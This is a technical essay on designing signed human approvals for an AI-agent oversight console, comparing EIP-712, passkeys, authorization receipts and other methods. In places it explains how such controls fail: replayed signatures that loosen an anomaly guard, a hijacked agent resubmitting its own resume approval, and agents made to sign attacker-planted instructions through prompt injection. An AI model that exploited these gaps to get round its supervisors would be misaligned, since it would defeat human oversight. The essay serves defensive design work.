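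Even those results would reveal little about the console. The 25 hypotheses cover questions such as whether agents specialise, finish their projects and follow the rules they have voted for. A fixed decision rule replaces the adjudicators, so nobody in the experiments logs in, reads a payload or signs one. Ruan and Zhang also exclude outside attackers from the tests. Testing the separation would require giving an attacker a live session and seeing what they could change.

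The authors also have an interest in the design. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a working paper that preceded *AgentCity* by a month, sets out the same separation of powers as part of a framework from NetX, the authors' organisation. NetX's white paper presents a Rules Hub and a Logging Hub as parts of its platform. It describes the behavioural limits in the Rules Hub as "immutable by design", whereas an *AgentCity* adjudicator can change many of the limits with one signature. The shared names are therefore no evidence that the signed procedure is in use anywhere.

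*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) simulates a similar arrangement, in which a halted agent can restart only through an automatic recovery procedure or a signed human decision. Over ten runs of 1,000 steps, every halt ended in one of those two ways. But a simple threshold rule made the "human" decisions, and with its default settings it resumed the agent almost every time.

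## What exactly does the signer sign?

When an adjudicator approves raising the anomaly threshold from 2 to 5, the wallet signs a 32-byte digest, not the form on the screen. The signature protects only the information that went into that digest, so any detail left out, such as the account that may submit the request, can change without invalidating the signature.

There are two common ways to sign an action. Wallets use EIP-712, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain. Passkeys, the key pairs that many websites accept in place of a password, use WebAuthn, a web login standard that can also be used to approve an action.

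### From eight fields to one digest

Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans point out in *EIP 712* that computers have long been able to sign a string of bytes, but people need to sign messages that mean something. Before their standard, a wallet typically showed its user a long row of hexadecimal digits to approve. They wanted wallets to receive named fields instead and convert them to bytes under two conditions. The same message must always produce the same bytes, or the enforcement point may reject a genuine signature. Different messages must never produce the same bytes, or a signature on one would also be valid for the other.

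The calculation starts with a type string, which lists the name of the action and the type and name of each field. For the threshold change it would look roughly like this:

```
ConstitutionalParameterUpdate(bytes32 paramId,uint256 oldValue,
uint256 newValue,bytes32 justification,address adjudicatorAddr,
uint256 timestamp,string missionScope)
```

The real string has no line breaks. Ruan and Zhang don't write it out in *AgentCity*, so some of the types are guesses. The first of their eight fields, `type`, becomes the name before the bracket. The hash function Keccak-256 turns the string into a 32-byte type hash, which is the same for every threshold change.

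The field names matter as well as the types. Two widely used kinds of Ethereum contract both have a function that takes an address and a number, but the number is an amount of money in one and identifies a particular item in the other. Bloemen and colleagues mention this clash as a reason to hash the names too.

Next, the wallet encodes each value as 32 bytes. The new value, 5, becomes 31 zero bytes followed by a byte equal to 5. An address is 20 bytes, so the wallet puts 12 zero bytes in front. Text can be any length, so the wallet uses the text's Keccak-256 digest. The seven values make 224 bytes, or 256 with the type hash in front. The wallet hashes those 256 bytes to get the struct hash.

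The struct hash identifies the action but not the system it is meant for. That is the job of the domain separator, another 32-byte digest. The wallet computes it in the same way from a short description of the destination, which can include:

- the name of the application, for example "Rules Hub"
- its major version, such as "1"
- the chain ID, a number that identifies the blockchain
- the address of the verifying contract, here the Rules Hub contract

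Designers can add a fifth field, an arbitrary "salt", if those four are not enough, and may leave out any fields they don't need. The payload Ruan and Zhang list doesn't specify a domain, so a developer would have to choose one.

Finally, the wallet joins two fixed bytes, the domain separator and the struct hash, and hashes the resulting 66 bytes. With ‖ for "followed by", the whole calculation is:

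```
typeHash        = keccak256(type string)
structHash      = keccak256(typeHash ‖ seven encoded values)
domainSeparator = keccak256(domain typeHash ‖ encoded domain values)
digest          = keccak256(0x19 0x01 ‖ domainSeparator ‖ structHash)
```

The signer uses the private key to sign this last digest. Bloemen and colleagues use a sample message in which a sender named Cow writes "Hello, Bob!" to Bob. According to the documentation for Ethers, a programming library, the message's digest is `0xbe609aee343fb3c4b28e1df9e632fca64fcfaede20f02e86244efddf30957bd2`. Nobody could tell from the digest that the message is a greeting, so the wallet needs the fields as well.

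The two fixed bytes at the start prevent a signature on one kind of data from being used for another. Ethereum wallets once had separate functions for signing transactions and arbitrary bytes. A dishonest website could present a transaction's bytes as an arbitrary message and use the resulting signature to move the user's money. An encoded transaction never begins with the byte 0x19, so a signature on a typed payload can't also authorize a transaction. The second byte, 0x01, distinguishes typed payloads from other kinds of message.

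A small change to the payload would make it easier to read. Ruan and Zhang put a digest of the justification in it, so a wallet can show only 64 hexadecimal digits. If they declared the field as text, the wallet could display the adjudicator's words. It would still hash the text before signing, so the signed message would not get longer and the contract would still need only the digest. The setting's identifier has the same problem, because the payload contains a 32-byte code instead of the readable name `deviationThresholdSigma`.

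### Which changes break the signature

The Rules Hub contract rebuilds the digest from the fields it receives and its own domain. It then uses a built-in Ethereum function to calculate the signing key's address from the digest and the signature. If a field has changed, the calculation normally gives an unrelated address that isn't on the list of registered adjudicators.

| Change after signing | What it alters | Does the signature still pass? |
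| --- | --- | --- |
| The new value becomes 4 | Struct hash | No |
| The scope changes from one mission to GLOBAL | Struct hash | No |
| Somebody substitutes a different justification digest | Struct hash | No |
| A developer renames or reorders the fields | Type hash, and so the struct hash | No, even if every value is the same |
| The request goes to another organisation's copy of the Rules Hub | Verifying contract, in the domain separator | No |
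| The request goes from a test blockchain to the real one | Chain ID, in the domain separator | No |
| Another account submits the request | Nothing | Yes |
| The submitter gives a wrong IPFS address for the justification | Nothing | Yes |
| Somebody submits the identical request again | Nothing | Yes |

The IPFS address is a minor gap, because an auditor who compares the document with the signed digest would notice the mismatch.

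The rows about destinations assume that the contract includes the domain fields and keeps them current. Sometimes a blockchain splits in two, with the same contracts at the same addresses on both sides. Zellic's *[FIXED] EIP-712 replayable signature in case of fork* is an audit finding about a lending project whose developers had removed the code that recalculates the domain separator after such a split, so a signature made for one side would have worked on the other. Zellic rated the impact high and the likelihood low.

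### A signature that works again in May

Suppose an adjudicator signs the change from 2 to 5 in March, perhaps to get through a week of mistaken freezes. In April a colleague signs a change back to 2. In May an intruder finds the March request, which anyone can read on a public blockchain, and submits it again (a replay). The fields, destination and signature are unchanged, so the contract calculates the same digest and finds the same registered adjudicator. The guard's threshold goes back up to 5, and the log attributes the May change to the adjudicator who signed only the March one.

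EIP-712 doesn't prevent signed messages from being repeated. Bloemen and colleagues leave it to each application either to reject repeated messages or to make sure that repeating an action has no further effect. Setting a threshold to 5 a second time has no further effect unless somebody has changed the threshold in between, in which case the repeated message sets it back to 5.

A nonce would stop the May replay. The contract could keep a counter for each adjudicator and require the next number in every payload. If the March payload had number 17, the contract would require 18 next and reject 17 from then on. Alternatively, each payload could contain a long random number, and the contract could keep a list of the numbers it has accepted and reject any repeats. Random numbers let an adjudicator sign several actions and submit them in any order, but the list keeps growing unless old entries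 can expire.

An expiry would also stop it. The payload already includes a timestamp, but that only helps if the contract compares it with the current time. If the contract accepted payloads for 15 minutes, it would refuse the March payload in May. It should also refuse future timestamps, because otherwise a hostile page could write next year's date into the payload and keep it valid until then.

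Checking `oldValue` doesn't help here because it only catches requests whose old value is out of date. The March payload lists the old threshold as 2, and the threshold is 2 again after the April reversal.

| Situation | Nonce | 15-minute expiry | Check of `oldValue` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The March request returns in May, after the reversal | Stops it | Stops it | Does not stop it |
| A colleague reverses the change at once and the request returns ten minutes after signing | Stops it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
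| An intruder withholds the March signature and first submits it in May | Stops it only if the adjudicator has since used that number for something else | Stops it | Does not stop it if the threshold is still 2 |
| A colleague lowers the threshold to 1 before the request arrives | Does not stop it if each adjudicator has a separate counter | Does not stop it | Stops it |

The signed message should include both a nonce and an expiry, because a compromised web server could tell the adjudicator that the submission had failed and keep the signature for later. The nonce would still be unused, so the expiry is needed to limit how long the server could wait before submitting it. Developers tend to know about the nonce, though perhaps not the expiry. *Signature Replay Protection*, a guide for contract developers on another blockchain, Starknet, requires a nonce in signed messages and also recommends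 a domain separator.

The payload in *AgentCity* has a timestamp and an old value but no nonce, and none of the contract's four listed checks uses either field. Whether the May replay works therefore depends on who may submit a request, which Ruan and Zhang leave unclear. If the contract accepts requests only from the adjudicator's own account, a stranger can't reuse the March signature. The stranger also can't resubmit the adjudicator's whole transaction, because Ethereum numbers each account's transactions and accepts each number only once. But if the contract accepts a signed payload from any account, anyone can copy the March signature into a new transaction.

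Replaying an order to resume an agent could be worse. Ruan and Zhang don't list the fields of that payload. If it contained only the action, the agent and the task, one approval could restart the agent after every later freeze. A hijacked agent with its own account might even resubmit the approval itself. *AgentCity* limits each adjudicator to two consecutive unfreeze decisions for the same mission. That would slow the replays, but the rule is meant to spread work among adjudicators and isn't a reliable defence against replay.

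*Flux Finance's KYC signature replay* (Carlos (Bloqarl), 2026) examines an old version of a registry that Flux Finance, a lending service, used for customers who had passed identity checks. The registry added a customer when it received a signed approval with a deadline, but it didn't record that the approval had been used. If an administrator removed the customer before the deadline, anyone could submit the same approval again and put the customer back. A separate sanctions check still applied, so reusing the approval restored one permission and not full access.

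### Approving an action with a passkey

A console can use signed approvals without a blockchain or a wallet. Many supervisors already have a passkey on a phone, laptop or security key, and WebAuthn can sign an action with it.

In an ordinary passkey login, the server sends a random number called a challenge. The device signs it, and the server checks the signature with the public key it stored at registration. An old login signature is useless because the next login has a different challenge. When the signer is approving an action, the server sends a digest of the action as the challenge instead of a random number.

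*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) explains that the browser first puts the challenge and the origin, which is the address of the website that made the request, into a short text called the client data. The device then signs its own authenticator data together with a hash of the client data. The authenticator data includes flags for whether the user touched the device and whether the device checked a PIN, fingerprint or face.

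To check an approval, the enforcement point verifies the signature over the authenticator data and the client data, reads the challenge in the client data, and compares it with a digest it calculates from the action. It should also compare the origin with the console's address. The browser fills in the origin, so a lookalike site can't enter the console's address there.

The challenge should include more than the action's digest, because otherwise two identical orders would have the same challenge. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that approves agents' tool calls, and its challenge is the hash of a message with five fields: a fixed tag, the digest of the call, an approval identifier, a nonce and, if the user wants to allow similar calls in future, the digest of that permission. The tag keeps the approval from being confused with anything else the same key might sign.

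Ganesan uses the same technique for a standing permission, or mandate. The mandate specifies an agent's key, the permitted sites and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. A person approves the whole mandate by signing its hash as a WebAuthn challenge. Existing passkey devices can do this unmodified because they sign whatever challenge they receive.

The device doesn't display the challenge, and it can't recover the action from a digest. The supervisor therefore relies on the web page, which may not show the action actually being signed. If a console uses one passkey for both login and approvals, a compromised server could also send the digest of an action as a login challenge, and the supervisor would approve the action while trying to log in. Separate keys would prevent this, provided the enforcement point accepts only the approval key.

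### What an authorization receipt contains

WebAuthn doesn't prescribe what goes into the action's digest. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a detailed format. Schrock works for EMILIA Protocol, the company behind the format, and submitted the document as an individual Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. The draft isn't a standard, and it changes often; the August 2026 version is number 12.

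The format begins with an action object, written in JSON, a common text format for named fields. For the threshold change, it might look like this:

```
{
  "ep_version": "1.0",
  "action_type": "setting.update",
  "target": { "system": "rules-hub.example",
              "resource": "deviationThresholdSigma" },
  "parameters": { "oldValue": 2, "newValue": 5,
                  "scope": "GLOBAL" },
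  "initiator": "ep:entity:operations-agent-3",
  "policy_id": "ep:policy:guard-settings@v4",
  "requested_at": "2026-03-12T09:00:00Z"
}
```

The software writes this object in a canonical form, a fixed arrangement with no room for variation, and computes its SHA-256 digest. SHA-256 is a widely used hash function that does the same job as Keccak-256 in EIP-712. The digest then goes into a second JSON object, the authorization context, which adds the circumstances of the approval:

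- **Destination.** An `audience` field contains the address of the system that should act on the approval. It has much the same purpose as the verifying contract in EIP-712.
- **Policy.** A digest identifies the exact version of the rules that required the approval. If the organisation changes the rules, the old approval no longer satisfies them.
- **Approver.** The context names the approver and states how many approvals the action needs.
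- **Nonce.** Each approver gets a different random value of at least 128 bits.
- **Time limits.** In Schrock's example, the context is valid from 17:21:05 to 17:36:05, exactly 15 minutes.

The example in version 10 left out the destination, even though the summary at the top of that version mentioned one. A developer who copied the example would have produced signatures that didn't identify the system they were for. Schrock has since corrected this.

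The digest of the authorization context becomes the WebAuthn challenge. Schrock requires the user-verification flag for keys held in a device, so the device must check a PIN or a biometric and can't accept a touch alone. The approver also signs refusals, so the record can show who refused.

For actions that need several approvers, the newest versions add a random value that all the contexts must share. The system receiving the approvals, or another component it trusts, must issue it. Without this value, an attacker might combine one person's signature from Monday with another's from Thursday and present them as a joint decision, even though the two people never approved the same request.

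Schrock designed the receipt for people who approve what an agent proposes, so it fits some interventions poorly. The initiator of an action is never allowed to approve it. In the example above, an operations agent proposes the looser threshold and the adjudicator signs. If the adjudicator proposed it instead, somebody else would have to approve it. That may be sensible for a global threshold but would be a poor rule for an urgent freeze, which one supervisor should probably be able to order alone.

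### Checking a receipt before and after the action

Before the action, the enforcement point receives an authorization bundle containing the approver's signature and the objects it covers. It recalculates the digests, checks the signatures and compares the audience with its own address. It also needs the current time, the current rules and, if the policy requires it, up-to-date information about revoked keys. If any of this is missing, the result is "indeterminate", which must not count as approval. A console that can't reach its list of revoked keys would therefore leave the threshold unchanged.

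After the action, the system produces a trust receipt, which an auditor can check without a network connection. The auditor needs the receipt and trusted copies of the relevant public keys, and takes six steps:

1. Recalculate the action's digest from the action object.
2. Recalculate the digest of each authorization context and confirm that it refers to this action and policy and to a different approver.
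3. Verify each signature, using a key that was valid when the context was issued.
4. Confirm that the initiator is not among the approvers, that no approver appears twice and that there are enough of them.
5. Check that the receipt belongs to a signed log. The receipt includes a short chain of digests that connects it to a digest of the whole log, so the auditor doesn't need the other entries.
6. Confirm that the signing and the action both took place within the time limits.

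Offline checks can't rule out replay. The receipt records that an approval was used once, but two servers with separate records could each have accepted it. Schrock therefore requires the system that carries out the action to record used approvals and update that record in a single step, so that two simultaneous requests can't both succeed. When Schrock's team removed this step from a formal model of the protocol, the proof software found a sequence of events in which the same receipt worked twice.

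The offline check also can't show that a key is still valid today, or that nobody backdated the signature. Someone who steals a key in June can write a March date into a context and sign it. If the order of events matters, the auditor needs independent evidence, such as a log entry that somebody else recorded before the theft. The auditor also relies on a directory to know which key belongs to the adjudicator. Schrock wants the organisation to sign that directory, because a service provider that controlled it could register its own key under an adjudicator's name.

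### Why both sides must write the message identically

A digest depends on the exact bytes of a text. The JSON texts `{"oldValue":2,"newValue":5}` and `{"newValue":5, "oldValue":2}` describe the same change, but their digests differ because the second orders the fields differently and contains an extra space. If the supervisor's browser hashed one and the enforcement point hashed the other, the signature check would fail even though nobody had tampered with anything.

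Schrock avoids this with the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, as do Kodathala and colleagues. The scheme sorts field names, removes unnecessary spaces and fixes how numbers are written. Kodathala and colleagues examined an approval system in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which writes decimal numbers the way Python does. Of five sample numbers, three would have given a different digest in a checker that followed the JSON scheme. The error is on the safe side, since it would block a genuine approval rather than let a false one through. But if the approval were an order to stop an agent, rejecting the signature could also be dangerous.

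EIP-712 avoids the problem by not supporting decimal fractions. *AgentCity* avoids it by storing a similarity threshold of 0.85 as the whole number 85. This makes the bytes unambiguous, but a signer who sees "85" has to know that it means 0.85.

The greater danger is that two different actions produce the same bytes. Suppose a developer joins the agent's number and the new limit without a separator. Then "agent 1, limit 240" and "agent 12, limit 40" both become "1240", and an approval of the second would also raise agent 1's limit to 240. EIP-712 prevents this with its 32-byte fields, and JSON with punctuation and field names.

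Even specialists find these ambiguities hard to judge. An older Ethereum format put a message's length directly before the message, both as ordinary characters. A text that began "42a" after the prefix could therefore be a 42-character message starting with "a" or a 4-character message starting with "2a". The total length distinguishes the two, so there was no actual collision, but Bloemen and colleagues report that the uncertainty led the hardware wallet maker Trezor not to implement the format as it stood.

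A JSON text might contain `newValue` twice, first as 3 and then as 5. Some programs would use the 3 and others the 5, so the console could show the supervisor a smaller change than the enforcement point makes. Schrock requires software to reject texts with repeated names, malformed characters, decimal numbers, very large integers or more than 64 levels of nesting. In Schrock's example, a payment of 2.4 million dollars appears as text in quotation marks, not as a number.

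Schrock publishes test cases for checking whether different programs give the same results on the same inputs. The three reference checkers, in JavaScript, Python and Go, agree on these cases, but they come from the same project and could reflect the same misunderstanding. A Rust checker by a different author passed 164 cases in July 2026, which is better evidence, though the test set has grown since then. The procedure for checking bundles before an action is newer and has only one reference checker, with 27 test cases.

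### Wallets and passkeys compared

Both methods tie a signature to one action and can include a destination, a nonce and an expiry. They differ mainly in the devices that hold the keys.

| | EIP-712 with a wallet | WebAuthn with a passkey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the private key is | In a program on the computer or in a hardware wallet | In a phone, laptop or security key; some passkeys are copied between a user's devices |
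| What the signing device receives | The named fields, if the wallet supports the format fully | A hash of the browser's client data |
| What it can display | The setting, values and scope, if it has a screen | At most the website and account, not the action |
| Who can verify the signature | Anyone with the fields, the domain and the signer's address | Anyone with the signed context, client data, authenticator data and public key |

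When an organisation registers a passkey, many devices can supply an attestation, a signed statement from the manufacturer about the type of device. Schrock recommends keeping the attestation as evidence that the key can't leave the hardware. The receipt format has separate labels for keys in a device, keys in software and keys that a service provider holds for the approver. An Ethereum address doesn't show what type of device holds its key, or whether the key is in a device, in software or with a service provider.

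Wallets are better than passkeys at showing the adjudicator what is being signed. A hardware wallet with a screen can calculate the digest itself from the fields and show, before signing, that the new value is 5 and the scope is GLOBAL. A passkey relies on the page to calculate the digest and display the fields.

With either method, both the server that requested the signature and an outside auditor can check it. But the auditor needs everything that went into the digest, and ordinary login software doesn't need to keep the client data after a successful login. A console that uses passkeys for approvals has to store that data with each action. A wallet is easier for a smart contract like the Rules Hub, because Ethereum's built-in function for recovering an address doesn't work with the kinds of key that Schrock specifies for passkeys. Passkeys are probably more practical for a company that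 runs its agents on ordinary servers, at least for actions where the company can trust the page to show the supervisor what the key will sign.

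## Why a signature and not a second login or a one-time code?

Before resuming the invoice agent, the console could require the supervisor to re-enter their password or enter a code from their phone. Either method would be simpler than a signature, which needs digests, nonces and registered keys, and would stop some attackers. These methods fail mostly when the attacker can swap the request the supervisor is confirming or controls the server that checks the confirmation.

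No method stops someone who has the supervisor's device and PIN, or who can force the supervisor to use them. The methods differ in how they handle the other five attackers: a thief with a copied session token, a hostile website, a hostile script in the console's page, an intruder on the console server, and malicious software on the supervisor's computer.

### Passwords, one-time codes and push messages

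A retyped password shows that somebody at the keyboard knows it. This stops a thief who has only the cookie, and a hostile website, which can't fill in the console's password box. But infostealers often take saved passwords along with cookies. A hostile script in the page, a compromised server, or malicious software on the laptop can also capture the password when the supervisor enters it and reuse it later.

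Some sites treat a session as freshly confirmed for several minutes after the password check, so that people don't have to keep retyping their password. A thief with a copied cookie can also act during those minutes, because the cookie belongs to the same session. Issuing a new cookie at each confirmation prevents this, unless the thief can copy the new one too.

One-time codes are harder to reuse than passwords because they soon expire. An authenticator app calculates each code, usually six digits, from the current time and a secret it shares with the server. A valid code shows that someone has the phone or has persuaded its owner to share the code. Neither a thief who has only a cookie nor a hostile website can generate one.

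A one-time code isn't tied to a particular request. If the supervisor types a code to resume agent 7, a hostile script, or malicious software on the laptop, can send the same code with a request to raise the tool-call limit to 200. If the server checks the code, an intruder on that server doesn't need one at all.

With a push approval, the server sends a message to an app on the supervisor's phone, and the supervisor taps "approve" or "deny". An intruder with a stolen cookie can trigger this message too, so the protection depends on the supervisor refusing requests they didn't make. If the message reads only "Is this you?", a supervisor who has just clicked the resume button will probably approve an intruder's request that arrives at the same moment.

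A push message that shows the action, such as "Raise the limit to 200 for all agents", is much better than one that doesn't, because a script or malicious software on the laptop can't alter the phone's screen. The server still writes the message and records the answer, so an intruder on the server can falsify both. Some apps sign the reply with a key stored in the phone. If the signed reply includes the action, the push message only delivers a request for a signature.

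### Step-up authentication

OAuth, the family of standards behind many company logins, has a procedure for demanding a stronger or more recent login in the middle of a session. Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, give the example of a shop that wants better evidence for an expensive purchase. On a console, the procedure would work like this:

1. The console sends the order to resume agent 7, together with its access token.
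2. The enforcement point refuses and returns the error `insufficient_user_authentication` with its requirements, such as a particular login method or a login within the last five seconds.
3. The browser takes the supervisor to the company's login service, which asks for a password, a code or a passkey.
4. The login service issues a new token that records when and how the supervisor logged in.
5. The console sends the order again with the new token.

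A thief with only the old token can't get past the third step, and a hostile website can't complete the login either. But the new token records that the user logged in, not which action they ordered. Bertocci and Campbell's sample token allows its holder to `purchase` and stays valid for 2,800 seconds, about 47 minutes, but doesn't list what the user is buying. A compromised console server could use an equivalent console token to resume agent 7 and then loosen the guard for every other agent, and so could a hostile script or malicious software that can reach the token. The standard also allows tokens that last only long enough for one call, which gives an attacker less time but doesn't specify which call to allow.

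Schrock's objection is instead that step-up authentication leaves no lasting evidence of the approval. Three months later, the company could perhaps show that the supervisor logged in at 14:02, but an auditor would have to rely on the company's own log to learn what the supervisor then approved.

### Sessions bound to a device

Another approach is to make stolen tokens useless. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes how a program can prove, with each request, that it holds the key its access token is tied to. The proof covers the method and address of the request but not its contents. A proof made for `/agents/7/resume` would therefore be invalid for `/settings`, but a proof made for a request to change a threshold to 3 would also match a request to change it to 5.

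Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) protect browser cookies in a similar way. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) explains that Chrome creates a key pair in the computer's security chip, and the server issues only short-lived cookies. To get the next cookie, Chrome must prove that it still has the private key. A copied cookie soon expires, and the thief can't renew it. This would have made the CircleCI intrusion, in which the intruder used an engineer's cookie remotely, much harder.

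Google, which develops Chrome, made DBSC publicly available on Windows in April 2026. It reports a "significant reduction in session theft" but gives no figures. Helme reports in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* that the macOS version arrived gradually. A browser without DBSC continues to use an ordinary cookie.

Report URI, a web security service, has offered DBSC at every login since 1 September 2026. Helme (2026) reports in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* that 67.7 per cent of its active sessions used DBSC three weeks later. Most of its users are security professionals and developers, so other sites may see a lower share. An oversight console, however, has few users and can require a browser that supports DBSC.

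The browser uses this key without asking the user. The web standards body W3C says in *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), the first public draft of the standard, that DBSC will not stop an attacker who is still on the user's device, because any program the user runs can probably sign with the key. A hostile script in the page can also use the session, since the browser renews the cookie for the script's requests too. DBSC doesn't stop forged requests from other websites or an intruder on the server either. But it does force malicious software to act from the supervisor's own computer, where the company has a better chance of detecting it.

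### Shared keys and database flags

A hash-based message authentication code, or HMAC, is the closest alternative to a signature. The supervisor's device combines the message "resume agent 7" with a secret key to produce a short value. The enforcement point has the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the results. If anyone changes the 7 to an 8, the results differ.

If the supervisor's copy of the key is in a separate device, an HMAC protects about as well as a signature against all five attackers. A copied cookie or a forged request isn't enough to authorize an action, and an attacker using a hostile script or malicious software has to trick the supervisor into approving one. An intruder on the web server has to do the same, provided the server never holds the key and the check happens elsewhere.

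Anyone who can check an HMAC can also make one. An intruder who copies the keys from the enforcement point can create approvals in every supervisor's name and use them wherever those keys are valid. Copying public keys would not let the intruder create approvals. Schrock also points out that whoever keeps an HMAC-protected log can rewrite it without detection, and therefore forbids shared keys in any step that an outside verifier relies on.

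An approval flag is simpler still. Each request has a row in the console's database, and when a supervisor clicks "approve", the console sets `approved` to true and adds a name and a time. The row can describe the action exactly. But a session is enough to set the flag, so the flag alone stops none of the five attackers, and anyone who can edit the database can approve an action or change who approved it. Schrock, whose company promotes signed receipts as the alternative, says that human approval typically takes this form. The flag is still useful for showing colleagues which requests are waiting, as long as the enforcement point doesn't act on it.

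### Four properties together

A signature made with the supervisor's own key, outside the browser, combines four properties:

- The authority to act lies outside the session, so a stolen session doesn't include it.
- The approval applies to one exact action.
- A component that does not trust the web server can check it.
- A third party can check it later without being able to forge it.

| Method | Authority outside the session? | One exact action? | Checkable without trusting the web server? | Checkable later by someone who can't forge it? |
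| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Password again | Yes, until the site treats the session as confirmed | No | No | No |
| One-time code from an app | Yes | No | No | No |
| Unsigned push approval | Yes | Only if the message shows the action and the reply covers nothing else | Only if a separate service sends the message and receives the reply | No |
| OAuth step-up | For the new login, but not for later uses of the token | No | The login, but not the action | No |
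| Device-bound session | No | No, though DPoP covers the request's address | With DPoP, the device but not the full action | No |
| HMAC with a key in a separate device | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Database flag | No | Yes | No | No |
| Signature with the supervisor's key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Surapani and colleagues want something like the second property when agents call tools, in place of broad trust granted at the start.

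HMAC lacks only the last property, so the case for signatures over HMAC depends on who needs proof of the approvals. A company might reasonably choose HMAC if it checks its approvals on one well-protected machine and never has to prove them to an auditor, a customer or a court, though it would have less protection if that machine were breached.

The supervisor must also control the key. Some services keep the keys on their own server and sign on a supervisor's behalf after a login. Anyone with the login can get a signature, and the service can sign without asking anybody. Schrock recommends treating such a signature as the service's claim that the person approved.

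### How European payment law ties a code to a payment

Banks faced the same weakness, because malicious software can wait for a customer to log in and then change the amount or recipient of a payment. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets detailed rules for strong customer authentication, which requires at least two of three kinds of evidence: something the customer knows, something they have, and a physical characteristic such as a fingerprint. The check produces an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once.

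For online payments, Article 5 adds "dynamic linking". The bank must tell the customer the amount and the payee, the code must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate it. If a customer approves €900 for a supplier and an intruder changes the amount to €9,000, the code no longer works. The bank must also protect the information it displays to the customer throughout the process. On a console, the agent, the setting, the new value and the scope would replace the amount and payee.

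The rule for batches is a less useful model. One code can cover several payments if it is specific to the total and the payees. As worded, this seems to let someone move money between the listed payees without changing the total. A console that lets a supervisor approve several actions at once should include every agent and every value in the signed message.

Dynamic linking is a good precedent for approving one exact action, but it doesn't require a signature by the customer. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that the regulation prescribes no technical solution and that the code need not come from the customer's device. A question submitted to the EBA describes banks that send the payment details and a matching code by text message for the customer to check. If the bank generates the code, an outsider can't tell from it whether the customer approved the payment or the bank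 fabricated the approval.

The EU is about to replace the law behind these rules with a Payment Services Regulation. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee approved the text on 1 December and that the final vote is due on 14 December. The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably from late 2028, and the current rules remain in force until then.

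One of the new provisions would suit an oversight console. When a customer raises their own payment limit by app or phone, the higher limit takes effect only after a delay, four hours by default. Customers can shorten the delay or switch it off, but that change is also delayed. A console could likewise delay raising an anomaly threshold from 2 to 5 by four hours, but lower a threshold immediately. Colleagues would then have time to notice a validly signed change that nobody meant to approve.

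### What non-repudiation means

Engineers often say that signatures provide non-repudiation, meaning that a signer can't credibly deny having signed. A supervisor who signs an approval can't plausibly claim that the company invented it or altered a database row, as they could if the approval were recorded with a flag or an HMAC.

A signer can still say that somebody else used the key. The signature connects the message to a key, and only the organisation's list of registered keys connects that key to a person. Schrock leaves proof of identity out of the receipt format for this reason. If a supervisor lends a colleague their hardware key and PIN, the colleague's approvals look the same as the supervisor's. If the organisation registers one person under two identities, that person can fill two places in a quorum.

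A signature does not show that anybody intended the action. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) examines agents that sign documents and software with keys in secure hardware. Nobody could copy the keys, but the hardware signed any request that came through a valid session, including requests that an attacker had planted in text the agent read. In trials with three models that followed such instructions, 18.1 per cent of the attacks succeeded without further safeguards. None succeeded once the researchers added checks, such as comparing the document with a digest registered beforehand or asking a person to confirm. A supervisor's key should therefore require a PIN or fingerprint for every signature, so that no agent can sign through a session the supervisor has left open.

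Even when the right person signs deliberately, they may not understand what a threshold of 5 would do, or may be acting under threat.

The new payment rules reflect this difference between a genuine approval and a free, informed one. The Portugal Brief reports that if a fraudster poses as a customer's bank and manipulates the customer into paying, the bank must refund the full amount, provided the customer promptly tells the bank and reports the fraud to the police. The bank can refuse only if it has objective reasons to suspect the customer of fraud or gross negligence. A company investigating a resume order that caused harm should likewise treat the supervisor's signature as good evidence of which key approved what, but it should still find out how the approval came about.

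### What signing costs, and when a simpler method is enough

Signing keys take effort to manage. Before a supervisor can sign anything, somebody has to check who they are and register their key. If an outside provider runs the list of keys, Schrock requires an administrator at the organisation, or a group of approvers already on the list, to sign each new entry.

Lost keys are a bigger problem. A supervisor who loses the key can watch the invoice agent but can't resume it. If the help desk will register a new key after a phone call, an attacker can call too, so the signatures are only as secure as the help desk. Registering a spare key in advance and keeping it somewhere else avoids most of these emergencies. For the rest, the company could require two colleagues to sign for the replacement. Under the new EU payment rules, authentication methods must not depend solely on a smartphone, according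 to *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, a summary by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox. A supervisor with a broken phone likewise needs another way to sign, and it should be as strong as the usual one.

Signing is slower than clicking because the supervisor has to find the device, read the action and enter a PIN. It also adds parts that can fail, such as the device itself or the list of revoked keys. Either problem could delay a supervisor who is trying to stop an agent from sending out payments.

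Signing may add little time for the supervisor, however. If a console already requires a passkey before important actions, it can use the action's digest as the challenge. The supervisor then makes the same gesture as for a second login and produces a signature for that one action. Most of the extra work falls to the developers, who have to build the check and store the evidence.

For low-stakes actions, a device-bound session and a fresh confirmation, such as a fingerprint scan, may be enough. The session makes a copied cookie nearly useless, and the confirmation shows that somebody is at the computer. This is sensible if the action affects a single task, anyone can reverse it quickly, and no outsider will need proof of who approved it. Pausing one healthy agent for ten minutes or silencing a minor alarm would usually qualify. An intruder could still pause every agent in turn, so the console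 should limit how many such actions a session can take.

Resuming an agent after a suspected hijacking needs a signature, because the agent may do irreversible damage before anyone notices. Loosening a threshold for all agents, clearing an emergency stop and registering a new signing key also need one. Schrock wants to reserve signed approval for rare, high-risk actions, partly because people who sign all day stop reading what they sign.

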